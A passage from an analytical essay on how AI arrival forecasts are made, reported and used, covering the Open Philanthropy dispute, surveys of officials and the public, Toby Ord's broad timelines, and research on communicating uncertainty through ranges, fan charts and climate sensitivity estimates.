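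He also suspected that superforecasters hired to study AI had told the foundation what it wanted to hear. He recalled them giving a 1% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another participant looked up what seemed to be the relevant tournament and found a figure of at least 5%.

The superforecasters' other predictions don't fit his theory well. In 2022 they expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra's report had already predicted a $1 billion run for 2025. Forecasters hoping to flatter the foundation would have moved towards her figure, but their forecasts were far below it.

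Yudkowsky answered that the foundation might secretly have wanted people to argue for longer timelines than its own. His opponent replied that one could just as easily invent a story in which it wanted the opposite. If both agreeing and disagreeing with a funder count as pleasing it, the forecasts can't be evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he should put more weight on the simpler explanation, that the superforecasters were honest and bad at predicting AI.

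The former researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI remembered the foundation trying to prevent this kind of influence. When the researcher asked a staff member for an opinion, the staff member declined to give one so that grantees would not tailor their work to it. The researcher found the refusal frustrating. The researcher thought people still deferred a lot to the foundation's views, but more because they respected its thinking than because it had money.

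The median could still have mattered under that explanation. Respondents to Clarke's 2022 survey deferred to Cotra more than to anyone but themselves. Researchers who adopted her 2050 median could have chosen slower projects without pressure from a grant officer. Old grant applications might show whether they did, since an applicant who expects AI in 30 years has little reason to promise results in three. Nobody in the dispute offered such evidence.

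### What governments have quoted

One participant in the LessWrong discussion found an official use of a median date. In 2017, Finland's foreign ministry worked with two Oxford groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project, on a report about existential risks. The report cited a 2014 survey, evidently Müller and Bostrom's, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that.

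The report gave the median without an early or late date, but followed it with a warning about the small sample, selection bias and the unreliability of subjective opinions. The participant offered the report as proof that, before ChatGPT, Oxford had promoted timelines shorter than 30 years. It is good evidence for that narrow claim, but it doesn't show that the date influenced a decision. The participant didn't identify anything that Finland did, or did sooner, because of the 2040 date.

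The better-known American example has the same gap. Vice President JD Vance reportedly read *AI 2027*, and an official who has read a scenario may well think about it when making a decision. But that doesn't show whether he believed the year or would have acted differently if the title had been *AI 2035*.

Officials also pick up dates from the trade press. On 19 November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the military news site Defense One, that according to experts, superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". The claim is accurate about the early end of current forecasts, but it becomes inaccurate if a reader forgets "as soon as" and remembers only "next year".

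People who follow AI policy disagree about how much such dates accomplish. In the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines*, one commenter credited well-grounded forecasts with drawing the attention of people in government to AGI when they would otherwise be working on other problems. Another doubted that timelines did much to convince officials or the public. Both could be right, since a forecast can draw officials' attention to AGI without changing what they do about it.

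No public record seems to show that a government would have handled a law, budget or international agreement differently if a Metaculus date, a survey median or the year in AI 2027's title had been ten years later. This is only weak evidence that medians have had no effect, because ministers seldom explain what in a briefing persuaded them, and a date could influence a meeting without appearing in its minutes. Demonstrating an effect would require a document that ties a deadline or a sum of money to a forecast, or officials willing to say what they would have done with a different forecast.

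### What changed local officials' minds

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and about 500 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

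The Metaculus medians fell by about 17 and 26 years between roughly the same two springs, but this overlap doesn't show that earlier dates made officials want regulation. ChatGPT came out between the surveys and probably influenced both the officials and the forecasters. A town councillor was far more likely to have heard of ChatGPT than of Metaculus. Hatz and colleagues mention ChatGPT's release as a likely influence, though they can't rule out others.

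The officials showed little urgency about AI. Across both rounds, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions.

The survey also contained an experiment, which used a question about whether AI's overall effects up to the year 2100 would be good or bad. It bears only weakly on median dates, whatever its result. The year 2100 was the end of the period the officials had to consider, not a date on which anyone expected AI to arrive. And an official's opinion of AI's effects is some distance from a willingness to regulate it. (Between the two rounds, the share expecting good effects fell from 37% to 22%, and the share expecting bad ones rose from 35% to 55%.)

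### Telling people different years

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a much more direct test by varying the arrival date itself. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups, according to UC Merced's summary of the study, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth was a control group.

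According to UC Merced's press release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text reported that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in many kinds of work, including programming, legal support, teaching and nursing. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated how worried they were about losing work, and said which policies they supported.

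Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast of AI taking jobs, they found somewhat more concern about unemployment than in the control group, but the same policy preferences.

When each text was compared separately with the control group, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a claim that disruption was about to begin. The result doesn't establish this, because one group can differ significantly from the control group while another narrowly misses significance, even if the two groups hardly differ from each other.

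If the study's four groups were equal, each had 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size would usually detect a difference of about eight percentage points in support for a policy, but would often miss one of three or four. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect of the stated year, but it could have missed a small one.

The press release reports that the forecasts did not meaningfully change how soon people expected automation to eliminate jobs, even though the stated dates were as much as 34 years apart. This resembles the anchoring experiment with random years described earlier, except that the text presented each year as what experts expected, so participants had a good reason to move towards it as well as a number to anchor on. Ordinary Americans, at least, don't seem to adopt an AI date just because they have read it.

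Because few participants accepted the early date, the study also could not test what happens when somebody comes to believe one. A minister who expects AGI in two years might support drastic measures. The texts were about jobs, not catastrophe or a race with China. Menon and Zhang also questioned the public, whereas the people who read a Metaculus median in a briefing are officials with some power to act on it.

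A better experiment would measure separately whether people believed the year, whether the event then felt closer, and whether that feeling changed what they wanted the government to do. *The As-If Machine* (2026) uses a similar design to study support for science funding. Its 1,007 participants either worked with an AI on a personal scenario, read a moving story about a girl cured of cancer, or did a similar writing task with no policy in it. In the personal scenario, cuts to research training had left the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment. The researchers planned in advance to measure how close the issue felt and whether closeness explained any change in support. For AI timelines, the same design could compare the effects of a median alone, a median with its range, and a dated story like AI 2027.

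### If the year passes

A headline year might also influence policy after it has passed. The argument is that people who were told to expect AGI in 2027 and don't see it will ignore the next warning, even if it is correct. In early 2026 Marcus was already using AI 2027's postponed dates against its authors. Yudkowsky, who fears AI far more than Marcus does, thought the title was a mistake for much the same reason. He had long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs", and in the December 2025 discussion he accused the AI 2027 team of sacrificing credibility "come 2027" for a short-term gain, to the detriment of people who were more cooperative.

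Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained in time. They had voted on it, and Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only the last would have been an improvement, though a colleague reminded him that its proposed web address, superintelligence2027.com, also included the year.

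Another reader doubted that the title would matter much. If AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still thinks of it as a normal technology, few people will criticize the authors over the year. If it hasn't, people would have criticized them even if they had called the scenario "AI 2029". Others argued that someone who believes AGI is close should say so loudly, partly so that everyone can see if they were wrong.

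When a forecast year passes without AGI, how much trust the forecaster should lose depends on the probability they gave to AGI arriving by then. Suppose an official starts out trusting two people equally, a forecaster who warns of AGI by the end of 2027 and a sceptic who gives it a 2% chance. The table shows how much the official should still believe the forecaster if 2027 ends without AGI.

| Forecaster's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Trust before | Trust after a miss |
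|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |

The first row is roughly Kokotajlo's position in early 2026, and the second is the middle of the range his group gave that November. Someone who knew only the title of AI 2027 might assume something like the third. That reader would lose nearly all trust in the forecaster after a miss, even though the forecaster never claimed a probability near 90%. A miss in 2027 would also hurt the group's credibility more now than it would have at the start of 2026, because the group has since raised its probability.

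Critics can also hold late dates against people, as Yudkowsky did when he attacked Open Philanthropy. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had made predictions too, if half-jokingly. In 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. In 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might "have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The reader took these to imply a median of 2028 to 2030 and reckoned that Cotra's forecast would prove better if AI that powerful arrived after 2037. Yudkowsky answered that he would rather say "I don't know" than give a lot of wrong numbers.

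None of them pointed to an official who had done less about AI because a date had passed. The fear that missed dates will discredit warnings is plausible, but so far in this dispute it is only a prediction.

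## Can a forecast be reported so that its range survives?

People can judge a forecaster fairly after a missed date only if they know what probability the forecaster gave that date. Most readers never see that probability, because people who repeat a forecast usually give only the year. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that no single number sums up a typical AI forecast well enough to plan with.

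### One median, four presidencies

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will match top human experts. The median was 2030. Ord divided the distribution by American presidential term. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later than that.

The next term contains the median and has the largest share of the probability. But there is a better than one-in-four chance that the AI arrives before that term begins, so an official who left the problem to the next administration could be too late. A plan that covered only the next term would have the timing wrong in nearly two-thirds of cases.

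Ord thinks early and late arrival of transformative AI need different plans. If it arrives in 2028, he expects much the same leaders, companies and technology as today. By 2035, China may have built a strong chip industry or invaded Taiwan, today's leading AI companies may have gone under, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from regulation.

Forecasts given as single years can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. One person might say AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that it will more likely take 10 to 20. Ord points out that both statements are true on his distribution, which has a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

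Officials can misuse a range too. Ord expects some ministers to pick whichever date in it suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts say it might not. Other ministers may wait for the uncertainty to clear, but it probably won't until the AI has almost arrived.

Ryan Greenblatt agrees with what he takes to be Ord's thesis, that people should plan around a wide distribution, but he thinks most of them should work on short timelines. He argues that few people are working on the problem now, so each one can do more. He also argues that if AI arrives soon, the world will resemble today's, which makes an early arrival easier to prepare for, and he considers an early arrival more dangerous. Finally, he expects preparations for an early arrival to stay useful if AI comes late, more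 than preparations for a late arrival would help if it comes early.

Two people can accept the same distribution and still disagree about the best plan, because that also depends on how much their work would achieve in each case. Given Kokotajlo's 28%, work aimed at the current term is the better choice if it would do more than 2.6 times as much good in the case it is meant for as the alternative would do in its own, by the same arithmetic as for Open Philanthropy's grants. Greenblatt's reasons all raise that ratio. Ord thinks that long projects can lower it, because organizations, research fields and books gain influence over many years.

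Ord and Greenblatt also start from different probabilities. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Greenblatt gives about even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. If the book must have its effect before that happens, it keeps only about half of its expected value.

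### The same forecast in seven formats

The table shows Kokotajlo's forecast in the formats that forecasters commonly use or propose. The 25% and 75% dates and the chances before 2030 and 2040 are interpolated from the figures Ord gives.

| Format | The forecast | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | How early or late arrival could be |
| Three percentiles | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2036 | The long tail, including a 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years away |
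| Five percentiles | The same, plus 10% by 2027 and 90% by some point after 2050 | Brevity |
| Chance by a fixed year | 28% by January 2029 | Everything after that date |
| Sentence | He can't rule out arrival before 2030 and thinks it will probably come before 2040 | The size of both chances, which are about 40% and 80% |
| Full curve | A chart that peaks in 2028 and has a long tail | Anything a person could repeat from memory |
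| Interactive model | A website where readers change the inputs | The forecaster's own judgment of what the model omits |

The sentence follows a wording that Ord suggested to a reader who wanted to answer friends honestly without drawing them a probability curve. It is easy to say and includes two dates. But "can't rule out" could describe a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and a careless listener may take the sentence to mean "between 2030 and 2040". Kokotajlo gave that decade only about 40%, no more than he gave the years before it. Replacing the hedges with numbers ("about 40% before 2030 and 80% before 2040") fixes both problems and adds hardly any words.

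The same reader had already tried telling friends that AGI could well arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most of them seemed to find this vague and unhelpful. Someone else suggested giving the quartiles, since American colleges publish the range of the middle half of their students' SAT scores and families manage to understand it. The reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew. A range of SAT scores is also easier to grasp than a forecast, because it describes many students who each have a score. AGI will arrive at most once, so people have to imagine the other possible dates.

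The chance by a fixed year is the most useful format for anyone with a deadline, but whoever picks the year can make the event sound likely or unlikely. A sceptic could accurately report that Kokotajlo gave only a 28% chance by January 2029, and a campaigner could just as accurately report that he gave a 76% chance by January 2037.

Publishing the full probability curve avoids having to choose which dates to report. However, Ord notes that the only feature that stands out on Kokotajlo's curve is its peak, and Kokotajlo thought arrival by that date was unlikely. An interactive model shows readers which assumptions change the date, but they see the default settings first. As a result, several newspapers reported a run using Lifland's inputs as the group's new forecast.

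### What does a range cost in trust?

Forecasters may worry that a wide range makes them look ignorant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, on whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust. Some participants read only a single figure, such as an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

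The table gives the combined results of the four online experiments, which had 4,249 participants. Each effect is the difference from the bare figure, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | Range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People who saw a range noticed the uncertainty and trusted the number slightly less, as they should, but their opinion of its source hardly changed. The vaguer verbal statement had worse effects on every measure. The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem a little less certain and had no significant effect on trust.

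In one of the online experiments, the word "estimated" did not make the figures seem any more uncertain. A journalist who writes "an estimated 2030" instead of giving a range therefore probably tells readers little about the spread.

These were all figures about the past or present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues came closer to the problem of AI timelines in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies infected with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source.

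Their second experiment, with 2,309 British adults, gave half the participants a forecast of about 591 deaths a day in the coming week. Some of them also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Across the current and forecast figures, adding a range did not significantly lower trust in the number or its source, but it also didn't make the forecast seem more uncertain. The average uncertainty rating was 3.94 out of 7 with the range and 3.99 without it. The range may have had little effect on trust because people took little notice of it.

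The evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw forecast COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. Their own second experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more.

Ranges for AGI are also far wider than the ranges in these studies. The top of the COVID-19 forecast was about three times the bottom, whereas Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from one year away to more than 25 years away. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of research on health advice, notes that people may receive narrow ranges better than wide ones. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling a range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed, perhaps because participants did not know what width was normal. Readers of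 AI forecasts may therefore need to be told that a 25-year range is wide.

People may also read their own opinions into a range. Van der Bles and colleagues describe earlier research in which people's beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected where in a range they thought the true value probably lay. A minister may therefore pick a convenient date, as in Ord's example, without realizing it.

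AI Impacts wrote in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public is "fine". The experiments support this for ordinary statistics and probably for short-term forecasts, but none of the participants read a forecast of AGI.

### After the forecast misses

Those studies measured trust just after people had read a number. A range should matter more later, when events differ from the central forecast. Central banks have long faced this problem because they publish inflation forecasts regularly and soon find out how wrong they were. The Bank of England has traditionally used a fan chart, which surrounds the most likely path of inflation with shaded bands that widen further into the future.

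*Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) compared fan charts with dot plots, box plots, speedometers and plain ranges. Both the public and experts understood fan charts well, and no other format was better at conveying both the expected value and the uncertainty. The researchers then tracked how the expectations of 1,600 British participants changed over four stages.

Economists call inflation expectations "anchored" when they stay near the central bank's target, which they consider desirable. McMahon and colleagues found that single-number forecasts at first anchored expectations slightly better than fan charts, which show a range of outcomes. But after a forecast error, the expectations of people who had seen a single number drifted away from the target, and those of people who had seen a fan chart drifted substantially less. The researchers call the chart an "insurance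 policy" for the bank's reputation. They also found that the public consistently underestimates uncertainty, and that seeing fan charts helps to correct this.

In an earlier laboratory experiment by Rholes and Petersen (2020), by contrast, participants who saw a distribution as well as a single number made larger forecasting errors, felt less sure of their own forecasts and found the central bank less credible. But participants' expectations helped determine inflation in that experiment, so it helped if everyone believed the same number, whereas public expectations of AGI in 2030 won't make it arrive then. The results on what happens after an error are more relevant to AI forecasters, though people have many chances to learn what a normal error looks like for inflation, which they don't have for AGI.

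The Bank of England has been moving away from its fan charts. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and advised it to scrap them. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, he thought the charts had weak conceptual foundations and that the public paid little attention to them. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations. Two years later, with a conflict in the Middle East disrupting energy prices, the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and, for only the second time in recent memory, no central forecast.

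Alan Taylor, who helps to set British interest rates, discussed that decision in a June speech, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). Scenarios avoid the false precision of a single path, but he warned that they can't show how likely each outcome is. He argued that if a bank doesn't give a central view, markets and commentators may supply one. He also repeated a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, that people shown three scenarios may take the middle one as the forecast.

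Taylor calculated that the Bank's usual method would have produced a forecast between the first and second scenarios. The third assumed energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of market expectations. A reader who mistook the middle scenario for the Bank's best guess would have expected a more persistent energy shock than the usual method assumed.

AI forecasters who refuse to publish a median can't stop readers from finding a year somewhere else, such as in a title. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty*, a 2026 review by the Bank for International Settlements, describes a compromise in which central banks increasingly use scenarios to complement their fan charts. An AI scenario could likewise come with a statement of how likely its dates are.

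### A range can stick as well

Climate scientists kept a range in circulation for decades. "Climate sensitivity" is how much the Earth eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In 1979 a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5°C to 4.5°C. According to Gavin (2006), in *Climate sensitivity*, Charney had results of 2°C and 4°C from two climate models and widened the range by half a degree at each end to allow for error. The 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave this range.

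In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues described this estimate as an "anchoring device". They meant a fixed point that kept scientists and policymakers talking about the same thing even though they used it differently, not the bias that Tversky and Kahneman studied. *Boundary Objects* (2022) summarizes their account. Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare one model with another. Once they had to brief governments, it became shorthand for how much warming to expect. In 1995 the IPCC's chair presented the range as one of his main messages to the first conference of countries in the United Nations climate treaty. Policymakers' interest then encouraged scientists to treat climate sensitivity as a property of the real climate and try to measure it more precisely.

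The range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C stayed the same while people changed what they used it for. A reader in 1995 could easily have taken it for a carefully calculated range of probabilities, when it had started as two model results with a margin for error. Later estimates may have been too uncertain to replace it, so its long stability doesn't prove that scientists were reluctant to move away from a familiar range.

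The range eventually narrowed. Sherwood (2020) raised the low end in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* after finding that three largely independent kinds of evidence agreed. Karlsen (2023) reports in *A comprehensive explainer of climate sensitivity to CO2* that the IPCC's likely range is now 2.5°C to 4.0°C. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least two in three. Without a stated probability, readers can't tell whether a range narrowed because researchers learned more or because they accepted a higher chance that the true value lies outside it.

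A range such as "2030 to 2050" for AGI could stick in the same way, particularly if people repeat it without saying whether it covers 50% or 90% of the probability. Adamczewski's suggested summary of the 2023 expert survey gives each date its own probability (20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103), which avoids this problem.

### What has to go with the year

A range is still of little use if readers don't know what event it refers to. Ord defines transformative AI loosely, as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. One reader objected that such thresholds are vague and may not be reached at the same time, so people could argue for years about whether AI had passed them. Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. "AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs" is easier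 to check, but its date may depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans. Planners would also have to work out how that date relates to the one they care about, such as the deadline for making AI safe. A reporter can quote the forecaster's definition without settling this argument.

The date a forecast was made matters because forecasts go out of date quickly. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved about two years earlier. An article that quotes the January figure in December without saying when he made it misinforms readers, even if it includes the full range.

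Stating a forecast's conditions helps people work out afterwards why it failed. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts assume a particular path for energy prices. Taylor notes that much of the Bank's largest recent error, in late 2022, came from the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Given the right energy prices and global conditions, the Bank's models would have predicted much of the inflation. AI forecasts need to be checked against their assumptions in the same way. If a forecast assumes that no government slows development, but governments do and the date passes, the forecaster may still have been right about the technology.

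Readers also need to know whose view the forecast is. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke, who ran the 2022 deference survey, proposed that people without their own views say whom they rely on, and how, instead of answering "median 2040", and that they ask other people how they reached their dates. In one of Clarke's sample answers, the speaker spent half an hour putting numbers into the biological anchors model and got 2030, but doesn't know whether to accept the report's assumptions. In another, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. If both had given only a year, a listener might have given the two answers equal weight.

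The proposal depends on people knowing when they are deferring, and a commenter doubted that they do. Someone who hears a technical argument for an early date may believe they are weighing the argument when they are trusting the person who made it. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments.

Greenblatt uses a related method to avoid what he calls "deference cascades". He usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to other experts. He adds that taking their views into account would widen his distribution somewhat and make his median later. He admits that he can't fully separate his own view from other people's, since he formed it by talking to many of them. Still, listeners who know whether his number includes other experts' views are less likely to count the same opinion twice.

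Kokotajlo's forecast, with these details, might read: "In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo personally gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by January 2029, and a 24% chance that this would take until after January 2037." That is already too long for a headline, even without the forecast's conditions. Even a careful reporter could not have added those at the time, because the AI Futures Project had not yet specified whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down.
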